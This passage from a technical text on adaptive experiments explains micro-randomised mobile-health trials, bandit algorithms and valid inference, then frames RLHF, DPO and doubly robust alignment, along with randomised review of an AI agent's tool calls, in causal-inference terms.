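| Reward | Log of steps in the next 30 minutes | Same | Seconds of good brushing, adjusted for delayed effects |
| Probability of a prompt | Fixed | Learned, between 0.1 and 0.8 | Learned |

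The figure of 91 comes from *Did we personalize?* (2023), a later analysis of HeartSteps. Published accounts give V1's fixed probability as 0.3 or 0.6, apparently depending on whether the number includes messages discouraging sitting still.

### Randomising one person hundreds of times

A micro-randomised trial randomises each participant at every decision point, whereas a SMART randomises a patient only two or three times. V1 had $37\times42\times5=7{,}770$ decision points, although the app sent nothing when a prompt would have been unsafe, such as when the user seemed to be driving.

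These trials are designed to estimate the excursion effect, the average effect of sending a prompt now instead of nothing on the outcome that follows shortly afterwards. Let $\bar A_{t-1}$ be the prompts that the lottery has produced so far, and $s$ the part of the context that interests the analyst. At times when the person is available for a prompt, the effect is

$$\beta_t(s)=E\big[\,Y_t(\bar A_{t-1},1)-Y_t(\bar A_{t-1},0)\mid S_t=s\,\big].$$

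The name "excursion effect" refers to a brief departure from the trial's usual randomisation. If the probability of a prompt is constant, the difference in average outcome between prompted and unprompted times in context $s$ estimates the effect. Otherwise, the analyst uses inverse propensity weights. The excursion effect averages over everything that $s$ leaves out, including earlier prompts, so it depends on how often the trial sent them. A blip function instead conditions on the person's whole history.

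Suppose a prompt adds 40 steps if the user got no prompt at the last decision, but only 10 if she did, because she is tired of prompts. In a trial that sends prompts with probability 0.3, the excursion effect is $0.7\times40+0.3\times10=31$ steps. With probability 0.6, it is 22. Both are correct, but prompting every time would gain the app only 10 steps per decision.

Liao and colleagues report strong evidence from V1 that suggestions also had less effect on real users the longer they had been in the study. *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019) used the V1 data to estimate the long-term average reward if the app always sent a suggestion at home or at work and never elsewhere. The result was 3.155, against 2.962 for sending nothing. On a natural-log scale, that difference is about 21% more steps, but its 95% interval runs from 2% fewer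 to 49% more.

Poor timing can also dilute the effect. Oralytics scheduled its prompts around the brushing times participants reported at the start. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, examined 9,660 half-days from 69 participants. The app sent a prompt in 3,319 of them. Participants brushed in 1,808 of those, and in 47.6% of these cases they had brushed before the prompt arrived. About 26% of all prompts therefore came after the brushing they were meant to improve. If late prompts do nothing, a timely prompt has about 1.35 times the average effect the trial measures. In a follow-up randomised trial, under way in 2026, the software learns each person's brushing times as it goes.

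### Thompson sampling with a linear model

Both trials use a form of Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. The HeartSteps version works with the model

$$R_t=b_t+(A_t-\pi_t)\,f(S_t)^{\top}\beta+\varepsilon_t,\qquad b_t=\alpha_0^{\top}g(S_t)+\pi_t\,\alpha_1^{\top}f(S_t).$$

Here $f(s)^\top\beta$ is the effect of a prompt in state $s$, $\pi_t$ is the probability that the app sent it, and $b_t$ is the reward expected before the app randomly chooses whether to send the prompt. The noise $\varepsilon_t$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$. The vector $\theta$ contains all the coefficients, and $\phi_t$ contains the terms that multiply them.

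1. **Prior.** Before the trial, assume $\theta\sim N(\mu_0,\Sigma_0)$. Liao and colleagues based these values on V1. For features without a significant effect, they set the prior mean to zero and halved the prior standard deviation.
2. **Posterior.** Each night, combine the prior with the person's data:
$$\Sigma=\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}+\frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_t\phi_t\phi_t^{\top}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \mu=\Sigma\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0+\frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_t\phi_tR_t\Big).$$
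3. **Probability.** At the next decision, compute the posterior probability that the effect is positive. With $\mu_\beta$ and $\Sigma_\beta$ for the parts of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ that belong to $\beta$, this is
$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{f(s)^{\top}\mu_\beta}{\sqrt{f(s)^{\top}\Sigma_\beta f(s)}}\right).$$
4. **Limits.** Replace $p$ with 0.1 if it is lower than that and with 0.8 if it is higher.
5. **Action.** Send the prompt with the resulting probability, and record that probability.

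Without the limits, steps 3 and 5 amount to drawing one value of $\beta$ from the posterior and sending the prompt if that value makes the effect positive. The limits guarantee positivity for later analyses. They also keep the algorithm learning in case a person's response changes.

The factor $A_t-\pi_t$ plays the same role as the treatment residual in the R-learner. Its average is zero in every state, so the estimate of $\beta$ stays unbiased even if the model for $b_t$ is wrong, provided the model for the effect is right. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (2017) tested this idea on the V1 records and estimated a 3.9% gain in steps over the fixed probabilities, compared with 1.6% for standard Thompson sampling.

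Oralytics updates its posterior weekly and uses one model for all participants. The trial's settings show why its designers pooled the data. The noise in the reward has a standard deviation of 62 seconds. If the effect of a prompt were the same in every state and the app sent prompts half the time, one participant's 140 decisions would estimate it with a standard error of 10.5 seconds. Suppose those data suggest a gain of 10 seconds, and the prior for the effect has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 17 seconds. The posterior then has a mean of 7.2 seconds and a standard deviation of 8.9 seconds, so even after all 70 days, the posterior probability that prompts help this person would be only 79%. Data from 72 participants would reduce the standard error to 1.2 seconds.

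Pooling assumes that people in the same state respond alike, and they probably do not. Trella and colleagues checked the choice by rerunning the trial 500 times in a simulator built from the 72 participants with usable data. Average brushing was 69.7 seconds per session with pooling and 69.4 with separate models. The difference is too large to be simulation noise but too small to matter for dental health. With separate models, noisier estimates roughly cancelled the benefit of personalisation.

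### Allowing for prompts that tire people

The algorithm above chooses the action with the best immediate result, so it is a bandit. In the example with fresh and tired users, a prompt adds steps in both states, so a bandit always sends one and gains 10 steps per decision. Prompting only fresh users gains 40 steps at every second decision, an average of 20 per decision. Including tiredness in the bandit's inputs doesn't help, because it would still choose 10 steps over none.

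A full sequential model would find the better policy, but it would have to learn how every state variable changes after every action. Liao and colleagues argue that users lose interest before such an algorithm has learned enough, since step counts are noisy and each person supplies only 450 decisions. Looking further ahead also makes the estimates more variable. Gazi and colleagues explain that a discount factor of $\gamma$ means planning over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ decisions, so a factor of 0.99 would require predicting 20 days of HeartSteps rewards. A bandit has to predict only the next half hour, so its estimates settle sooner, but they are biased towards sending too many prompts.

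HeartSteps V2 adds the delayed effect back through a single number, the dosage $X_t$. At each decision the dosage shrinks by 5%, and it rises by 1 if the user has had a suggestion since the last decision. Each night, the software solves a small Markov decision process in which prompts affect the future only through the dosage, while the rest of the context varies independently of them. Let $H(x,a)$ be the future reward in this model after action $a$ at dosage $x$. The delayed cost of a prompt is

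$$\eta(x)=\gamma\,\big[H(x,0)-H(x,1)\big],$$

and step 3 now uses the probability that $f(s)^\top\beta$ exceeds $\eta(x)$ rather than zero. In the example, with almost no discounting, leaving a user fresh instead of tired is worth 20 steps. The rule becomes "prompt if the immediate gain exceeds 20", which is the best policy. With $\gamma=0.9$ the cost is 19 steps and the policy stays the same. Below $\gamma=1/3$ the cost drops under 10, and the algorithm goes back to prompting every time.

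The small model is wrong in detail, since a prompt can also affect tomorrow's activity and mood, but it has few unknowns and so adds little variance. Oralytics makes a similar correction in the reward, which combines the brushing score with a tuned estimate of a prompt's later effects. In the example, subtracting 20 steps from the reward whenever a prompt is sent leaves 20 for fresh users and −10 for tired ones, and an ordinary bandit then learns the right policy. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) describes this as approximating full reinforcement learning with a contextual bandit.

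In simulations based on the V1 participants, the HeartSteps algorithm did better than standard Thompson sampling for 29 of 37 people. The average gain in total reward was 29.8 over 450 decisions, equivalent to about 7% more steps at each. The two algorithms differed in both the term for delayed effects and the factor $A_t-\pi_t$, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

In the half hour after a decision time, the first eight V2 participants took on average 125 more steps than in their first week, before they had the app. There was no control group, so the novelty of the app or better weather could have caused the increase. Data from two participants revealed faults in the design. One did not respond to suggestions, and the app kept sending them with probability 0.2 to 0.4 even after their estimated effect fell below zero. Another responded strongly until about 10 July,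 but the probability of sending a suggestion did not fall until 16 July, because the algorithm's term for delayed harm reacted too slowly.

An algorithm that has to learn about delayed harms from scratch tends to perform badly at first. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) uses simulations built from 42 HeartSteps participants, in which both surveys and prompts reduce the user's engagement. When surveys did very little harm, an algorithm that never sent them earned the highest reward. The algorithm that had to learn how harmful they were fell behind early and gained ground later, a pattern that favours simple methods in short trials.

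### Learning a two-stage regime online

If each person faces only two decisions, an algorithm can model the delayed effect directly. *DTR Bandit* does this for patients who arrive one after another and each receive two treatments. It assumes that the first reward, the patient's condition at the second stage and the second reward are linear in the preceding condition. For each new patient, the algorithm estimates the second-stage Q-function, uses its maximum to estimate the first-stage Q-function, as in ordinary Q-learning, and chooses a treatment.

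The algorithm keeps two sets of estimates, one unbiased but imprecise and the other biased but much more precise. It uses the first set where one treatment is clearly better and the second where the two are close. If few patients have nearly equal treatment options, expected regret after $T$ patients then grows only like $\log T$, the best rate any algorithm can achieve in this setting. Increasing $T$ from 100 to 10,000 doubles $\log T$ but multiplies $\sqrt T$ by ten.

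The guarantee covers the whole two-stage regime, including the harm that a poor first treatment does at the second stage. HeartSteps has no comparable guarantee for the delayed harm of its prompts. The two-stage guarantee assumes linear transitions between stages, which is easier to defend for two clinic visits than for 450 moments in someone's daily life.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

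At the end of a trial, the researchers want to know how well the prompts worked. Suppose 50% of users respond to a message. The app tries it on 100 people, so the estimated response rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If fewer than half respond, the app drops the message. Otherwise, it sends the message to 300 more people.

| | Average estimate | Standard error an analyst would report |
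|---|---|---|
| Message dropped after 100 people | 46% | 5 points |
| Message sent to 400 people | 51% | 2.5 points |

The estimate averages 48.5% over both cases, although the true rate is 50%. When a message does badly early on by chance, no further data correct its low average, but when it does well by chance, it is sent more often and the extra data pull its average back down. Larger samples do not fix this, because the bias shrinks only as fast as the standard error. The estimate's distribution also stays lopsided, while ordinary confidence intervals assume a symmetrical bell curve around the true rate.

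Frequent decisions make the problem worse. Suppose the app sends the message to 100 people a week for up to ten weeks, but stops permanently once the ordinary 95% interval is entirely below 50%. The final interval then misses the true value in about 12% of trials instead of 5%.

Inverse propensity weighting removes the bias if the app never drops a message completely, but the variance of a weighted outcome is proportional to $1/\pi_t$. Suppose two messages are equally good, and after the first month the algorithm sends the leading one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Early luck then determines whether a message's later outcomes have a variance factor of 1.1 or 10. Across repeated trials, the message's estimate follows a mixture of two distributions, one for each factor, and the estimate also includes the early results that determined which factor applied.

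### Repairing the intervals

Adaptive weights even out this variance. If the propensities don't depend on the context, multiplying each weighted outcome by $\sqrt{\pi_t}$ gives every term the same variance. The estimate is the sum of these terms divided by the sum of the factors $\sqrt{\pi_t}$. Each factor depends only on earlier data, so it introduces no bias, and the estimate is approximately normal in large samples.

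Syrgkanis and Zhan (2023), in *Post Reinforcement Learning Inference*, extended adaptive weights to people who receive several treatments in sequence. Their model has a linear blip function for each stage. They estimate the effects by g-estimation, starting from the last stage, but weight each person's contribution at each stage using the information available at that point. They then estimate a policy's value by subtracting from each person's outcome the estimated effect of every departure from the policy. This avoids the long products of propensity ratios that made the sepsis estimates unstable.

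Their guarantee holds only if the algorithm reduces exploration slowly enough. If exploration declines like $n^{-\alpha}$ after $n$ people with $L$ stages each, the error of the normal approximation shrinks only if $L\alpha<1$. After 10,000 people, the exploration probability must still be at least about 0.01 with two stages and about 0.4 with ten. The ten-stage requirement leaves the algorithm little room to act on what it has learned. In Syrgkanis and Zhan's simulations, unweighted intervals were too narrow in some cases and too wide in others, while weighted intervals had close to the intended coverage.

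Pooling also means that participants are no longer independent samples. If the first few Oralytics participants respond unusually well, the shared model sends more prompts to everyone who joins later. In 2022, Kelly Zhang, Lucas Janson and Susan Murphy proposed a remedy that treats each person's whole record as one unit and adds a term to the standard error for that record's influence on the shared policy. The remedy works only if the probabilities of sending a prompt change smoothly with the data. The Oralytics algorithm therefore replaces the yes-or-no test of whether the sampled effect is positive with an S-shaped function of the effect's size. In Oralytics simulations reported in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, one smooth rule, Boltzmann sampling, earned about as much reward as $\epsilon$-greedy and gave more replicable conclusions.

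Some trials also need to check the results as they arrive, so that they can stop early. An analyst who computes an ordinary 95% interval at ten evenly spaced checks will exclude the true value at least once in about 19% of trials. Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, use always-valid intervals instead, which contain the truth at every check simultaneously with 95% probability. After $n$ participants, the interval around the doubly robust estimate $\hat\Delta_n$ is

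$$\hat\Delta_n\pm\sqrt{\frac{2\,(n\rho^2\hat\sigma_n^2+1)}{n^2\rho^2}\,\log\frac{\sqrt{n\rho^2\hat\sigma_n^2+1}}{0.05}}\,,$$

where $\hat\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the individual scores and $\rho$ determines the sample size at which the interval is tightest. With $\hat\sigma_n=1$ and $\rho$ chosen for 100 participants, the interval after 400 extends 0.15 either side of the estimate, compared with 0.098 for the ordinary one. Matching the ordinary width takes about two and a half times as many people. The guarantee is approximate and applies only after an initial period, but it does not require the bandit's own reward model to be right, because the trial knows its propensities.

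### When the bandit's model is wrong

A bandit model ignores delayed effects by design, so it is wrong when prompts tire people. Even the immediate effect of a prompt is rarely linear. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* shows that a wrong model can prevent the algorithm from settling on a single policy. LinUCB, for instance, may oscillate or converge to any one of several policies.

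For example, suppose the context $x$ is 1 or 2, equally often. A prompt earns 3 when $x=1$ and 2 when $x=2$, while no prompt earns 1.2 in either case, so the app should always send one. The algorithm wrongly models the reward of a prompt as $\theta x$. If it sends prompts in both contexts, least squares gives

$$\theta=\frac{1\times3+2\times2}{1^2+2^2}=1.4,$$

with predictions of 1.4 and 2.8. Both exceed 1.2, so it keeps sending them. But if an unlucky start stops the prompts at $x=1$, the later data all come from $x=2$, and $\theta$ approaches 1. The predictions are then 1 and 2, so the algorithm never returns to $x=1$, where prompts work best. Even LinUCB's bonus for uncertainty cannot rescue it, because every observation at $x=2$ also makes the model more certain about $x=1$.

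Two teams running the same trial could therefore report different values of $\theta$, 1.4 and 1.0, each with a narrow interval. If every action always has a nonzero probability, both teams can recover 1.4, the best linear fit for the whole population, by weighting the regression by inverse propensities. Smooth rules for choosing actions help the policy settle, as do bandits that explore without using the context. The 2025 version of the paper required the action probabilities to converge, but the 2026 version requires only that the inverse propensities settle after rescaling. This allows an action's probability to shrink towards zero like $t^{-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha$ below 1, whereas some earlier methods for estimating a policy's value allowed $\alpha$ only up to 1/2.

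Both versions assume that each round's context and potential outcomes are independent of earlier rounds. They therefore allow for a poorly chosen reward model, but not for people tiring of prompts, which makes a bandit the wrong model for them.

### Today's participants and later patients

The variance of a prompt's estimated effect is proportional to $1/(\pi(1-\pi))$, where $\pi$ is the probability of sending the prompt. To reach the same precision as an app that sends prompts half the time, an app that sends them with probability 0.1 needs 2.8 times as many decisions, and one that sends them with probability 0.01 needs 25 times as many. HeartSteps V2 keeps the probability between 0.1 and 0.8, so researchers can use its data to answer later questions. With the floor of 0.1, a user who gains nothing from suggestions still receives about 45 of them in 90 days if she is always available. With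 the ceiling of 0.8, a user who always benefits misses about one useful suggestion a day.

A poorly chosen drug dose can do more harm than an unwanted message. Kanrar and colleagues study trials that compare several doses of a new drug, where equal randomisation gives many people a poor dose. Their algorithm runs one Thompson sampler for efficacy and one for safety, and combines the two with a weight that the researchers set in advance. It begins with equal randomisation, and they recommend keeping the probability of assigning each dose above a minimum.

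*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app that can notify people with high blood pressure when they arrive at a grocery store or restaurant. The team chose Thompson sampling partly because its random choices permit statistical inference afterwards. No sensor can detect whether a person chose low-salt food, so the reward is whether they open the app within 30 minutes. If someone has learned to choose low-salt food without the app, the algorithm receives no reward and may stop notifying them. The team accepted this because it also limits the burden of notifications.

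### Did the algorithm really personalise?

Thompson sampling makes random choices and then learns from their results, so a chance pattern can look like a real effect. *Did we personalize?* introduced a resampling test to check for this and applied it to HeartSteps. Trella and colleagues used the test on 16 states in Oralytics, such as an evening after a week of poor brushing. The test has four steps for each state.

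1. Trace the estimated effect of a prompt in that state, divided by its posterior standard deviation, through every weekly update of the real trial.
2. Build a simulator from the participants' data, and alter it so that prompts have no average effect in that state.
3. Run the whole trial 500 times in the simulator, with the same algorithm and start dates.
4. Compare the real path with the simulated ones.

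For participants who had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before, the estimated benefit of an evening prompt rose well above the paths simulated without any effect. For those who had brushed almost ideally and had opened the app, morning prompts appeared ineffective, and this pattern was also clearer than chance would explain. Here the data outweighed the prior, which had favoured prompts for people who had opened the app. Poor brushers who had received many prompts seemed to benefit from a morning prompt, but the simulations produced very similar paths.

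The test depends on the simulator, and with 16 states, one or two could stand out by chance. Because the Oralytics model is shared, "personalised" means adapted to a person's current state rather than to her own past response to prompts. Learning where prompts work also does not show that anyone brushed better as a result. Trella and colleagues leave the trial's main health analysis to a separate report.

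A direct test of the benefit randomises people between a learning algorithm and a fixed one. LowSalt4Life 2 includes this comparison after two months, when it randomises the participants who receive notifications either to stay with the fixed probability of 0.8 or to switch to the personalised version.

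## Language models: one reply as a bandit, a long task as a treatment regime

A language model answering a question chooses among all the texts it could write, rather than just whether to send a notification, as a phone app does. Developers first train the model to imitate a large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further so that people rate its replies more highly. If every conversation consists of one question and one reply, fine-tuning is a contextual bandit problem. The question, or prompt, is the context, the reply is the action and the rating is the reward. The model is the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible reply.

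*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of fine-tuning on ratings, as a bandit of this kind with one addition. The policy pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. With $x$ for the prompt, $a$ for the reply and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the objective is

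$$\max_\pi\;E_{x}\,E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right].$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they separate. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of separation. The best policy has a closed form, which *EXACT* (2026) derives with a Lagrange multiplier:

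$$\pi^*(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}.$$

A shorter proof is to solve this equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt, the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, so it is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose the reference model gives reply A with probability 0.9 and reply B with probability 0.1, and B's reward is one point higher. The best policy gives B 23% of the time if $\beta=1$, 45% if $\beta=0.5$ and almost always if $\beta=0.1$. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the reply with the highest estimated reward, and that estimate is often too high. The penalty limits the harm from these overestimates. It also prevents fine-tuning from introducing any reply to which the reference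 model gives zero probability. The sepsis system R-LLMC has the same restriction.

### Propensities that a developer can compute

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each, so the developer can calculate a reply's propensity by multiplying its tokens' probabilities. A clinic, by contrast, has to estimate how likely its doctors were to prescribe a drug. The developer can also generate many replies to one prompt and show a rater two of them side by side, whereas a patient cannot take two treatments and report which worked better.

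However, the computed probabilities are not quite exact. Developers usually generate replies with one program and train the model with another, and small numerical differences lead the two to give the same token different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found cases where even the most probable next token differed between the two programs, although both used the same model.

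The obvious correction is to weight each token by the ratio of its two probabilities. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured these ratios in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The programs sometimes chose different subnetworks, and a few ratios became very large. With exact weights, the bound on the squared error of a training step was more than twenty times the bound without weights.

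Yu and colleagues explain the ratio in terms of odds, which the sensitivity analysis for hormone therapy also used to measure errors in propensities. Let $p$ be a token's probability in the training program, and let its odds there be $c$ times its odds in the generating program. The weight is then

$$p+(1-p)\,c.$$

If $c=3$, the weight is 2.8 for a token with $p=0.1$ but 1.02 for one with $p=0.99$. A fixed cap on the weights therefore mostly affects improbable tokens, even when the mismatch between the programs is the same for every token. Yu and colleagues cap $c$ instead. Of the corrections they tried, this one gave the highest average score across five mathematics benchmarks for each of three models.

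These token weights correct for the change in each token's probability given the text before it, but not for the change in the probability of reaching that text. Correcting for the whole reply would require multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, which causes the same problem as in sepsis. If a new model makes each of a reply's 500 tokens 1% more probable, the whole reply becomes 145 times as probable.

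A language model also has far more possible replies to choose from than AI Clinician had actions. AI Clinician had 25, few enough to count how often doctors took each one. A log of conversations may never contain the same long reply twice, so an analyst has to assume that findings about one reply also apply to similar replies.

### Rewards learned from choices

Raters find it easier to compare two replies than to score one. To turn comparisons into rewards, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $a'$ is

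$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,a'))}}.$$

Raters thus prefer a reply 73% of the time when its reward is one point higher than the other reply's. Only the difference between two rewards matters, as in A-learning, so adding a constant to the reward of every reply to a prompt changes nothing.

One common approach fits a reward model to the comparisons and then improves the policy by reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Solving the closed form for the reward gives

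$$r(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

and the last term cancels when one compares two replies to the same prompt. DPO therefore fits the policy directly to the comparisons.

PPO is vulnerable to errors in the estimated reward, and DPO to errors in the reference probabilities. In the example with $\beta=0.5$, if a developer wrongly believes that the reference model gave A and B equally often, DPO learns to give B 88% of the time instead of 45%.

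### Doubly robust preference optimisation

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, considered texts that readers had rated numerically. They defined a reader's potential outcomes as the responses she would give to every possible text. Ratings from the internet are confounded, because people who use hate speech are more likely both to read it and to rate it well. If a crowdsourcing platform assigns texts to readers at random, an analyst knows the propensities and can use inverse propensity weighting. Lin and colleagues also gave a doubly robust version. An analyst can fit its outcome model to confounded ratings, because the randomised ones correct the model's errors.

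Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, extended the idea to comparisons. They measure a policy by the probability that a rater prefers its reply to one from the reference model. Estimating this takes two models:

- a preference model $\hat g(x,a,a')$, which predicts how often raters prefer $a$ to $a'$
- an estimate $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of the policy that wrote the replies in the data.

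The reward model and the propensities can each be wrong. People's preferences may be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no Bradley–Terry reward can represent. The replies may also come from someone else's model or a mixture of models, so the developer doesn't always know their propensities.

For a prompt with replies $a_1$ and $a_2$, let $z$ be 1 if the rater preferred $a_1$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_j=\pi(a_j\mid x)/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j\mid x)$. The estimate averages

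$$\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{2}E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,a,a_j)\big]+\frac12\,(w_1-w_2)\big(z-\hat g(x,a_1,a_2)\big)$$

over the data. The first part is the preference model's prediction, and the second corrects it with the observed choices. Each comparison counts in both directions, which reduces the variance.

The table applies this to a policy that always gives reply B in the earlier example. Raters prefer B to A 73% of the time and choose at random between identical replies, so the true value is $0.9\times0.73+0.1\times0.5=0.71$. The wrong preference model predicts 0.5 for every pair, and the wrong reference policy gives each reply probability 0.5.

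| Preference model | Reference policy | Preference model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

Xu and colleagues then choose the policy that maximizes this estimate minus a divergence penalty, in a method they call DRPO. In their bound on the reward lost by the learned policy, the errors of the two models appear only as a product. The corresponding bound for PPO contains the reward model's error on its own, and the one for DPO contains the reference policy's error. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that DRPO always does better. They also assume a limit on how much more probable any reply can be under the new policy, a form of positivity that is hard to satisfy for long texts. In practice, Xu and colleagues clip large weights, which brings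 back some bias.

They tested the estimator on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the preferences, so the true value was known to be 0.681. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with a model that lacked the first round of fine-tuning, or both. Across 500 simulations, the error fell substantially with more data when at least one model was right, but hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons when both were wrong.

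A second test used summaries of Reddit posts, for which the available reference model was imperfect. With GPT-4o judging the summaries, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons with seven variants of DPO. It also beat PPO and ordinary DPO. In dialogue, the same version of DRPO won 57% of comparisons with PPO but was only about equal to DPO. A version with a more general preference model did best on prompts like those in training. On a broader set of instructions, it performed about as well as variants of DPO designed for noisy labels.

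The judge in these tests was a language model. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) lists known biases of such judges, including preferences for longer answers, for the answer in first position and for models similar to themselves. It proposes a form of DPO that trains on cheap AI judgments and uses human judgments to correct their systematic errors. The AI judge thus takes the role of the outcome model in doubly robust estimation. Without any human labels, collecting more AI judgments would only give a more precise estimate of the judge's preferences.

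### Who wrote the prompt

A preference model that fits its raters perfectly may still be wrong about other users. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that users often write the prompts whose replies they rate. Medical experts, for example, ask about specialised topics, receive replies full of jargon and may like them because of the jargon. A reward model trained on their ratings could then predict that everyone who asks about medicine wants jargon. The rater's expertise is a confounder because it affects both the texts she sees and how she rates them.

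The replies are random given the prompt if the model drew them without using anything else about the user. The data therefore correctly show which of two replies is preferred, on average, by the people who write such prompts. This is enough if the future users who write each prompt resemble the raters who wrote it. Confounding becomes a problem when a developer wants to know what one group would think of replies to another group's prompts.

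Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful the replies were and others how harmless, and the two groups had written different kinds of prompts. An earlier project had added artificial labels for each group's texts, based on the other group's standard. When each standard appeared with only one kind of prompt in training, three different reward models were less than 55% accurate on the opposite combinations, little better than guessing. Mixing the combinations in training raised accuracy, as did using a network trained to keep its summary of the text from revealing which standard the rater had used. These networks received the rater's standard as an input, but a company usually wouldn't know it.

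A related problem arises when two qualities of a reply nearly always occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took conversations scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and created preferences that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They varied the correlation between the two qualities in training, then tested the reward models on new replies.

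| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so a developer who tested only on similar data would miss most of the weakness. Positivity has to hold for combinations of qualities rather than for exact texts. The developer can improve positivity by generating unusual combinations, such as replies that are truthful but ignore the instructions.

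Confounding can also come from the software that chooses which model answers. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that sends harder questions to a larger model. The larger model may then have the lower success rate in the log, just as the drug in the clinic with 200 patients had the lower recovery rate. Adjusting for the prompt can correct the comparison if the software's choice depends only on the prompt and positivity holds.

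### Reviewing an agent's work at random

The bandit description fails when one reply affects the next prompt. For example, a clarifying question may earn a poor rating by itself but lead to a much better answer later. The description also fails for an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a database search. Frauen and colleagues describe an agent's run as a sequence of actions and intermediate results that ends in one outcome, which makes it a treatment regime for a task instead of a patient.

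*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, Stanford, November 2026) examines when it helps to check an agent's work. The main experiment used τ-bench Retail, a test in which an agent handles orders for simulated customers under a store's rules. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, a virtual coin toss determined whether the call went ahead or a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed it first. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. This is a micro-randomised trial design, with review as the treatment and success on the whole task as the outcome.

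The team ran 228 tasks ten times, giving 2,280 runs for each of two agents, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. They estimated three quantities for each type of tool call:

- the blip effect of one review on final success if later reviews remain random
- the blip effect of one review if no later reviews take place
- the gain from reviewing every call of that type and no others, compared with never reviewing.

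These can differ a great deal. Suppose a run contains two calls of the same type, and the task succeeds only if the reviewer sees at least one of them. Averaged over both calls in the randomised runs, the blip effect is 0.5 if later reviews are random and 0.75 if there are none. The policy of reviewing both calls gains 1, because the task always succeeds under that policy and always fails without any reviews.

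For random later reviews, Sawarni and colleagues used doubly robust scores with the known propensity of one half. Evaluating a policy by weighting would run into the same problem as in sepsis, because with ten proposed calls per run, only about two of the 2,280 runs would match a given policy throughout. They therefore estimated blip functions by g-estimation and computed each policy's value from

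$$V(\pi)=E\Big[\,Y+\sum_t\big(\pi(H_t)-A_t\big)\,b_\pi(H_t)\Big].$$

Here $A_t$ is 1 if the coin toss led to a review, $\pi(H_t)$ is 1 if the policy would have reviewed, and $b_\pi$ is the blip effect when later reviews follow the policy. In the example with two calls, 75% of the randomised runs succeed. For the policy of never reviewing, the formula subtracts from 0.75 both 0.5 for reviews of the first call and 0.25 for reviews of the second call when the first was not reviewed, which gives the correct value of zero. The method needs no Markov state and no access to the agent's internal workings, but the blip model must be correct.

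For GPT-5 nano, review raised success both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. The effect was clearly positive for calls that cancelled orders or changed items, but uncertain for calls that changed payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect of reviewing calls that read data was close to zero, although reviewing calls that fetched a customer's account details helped.

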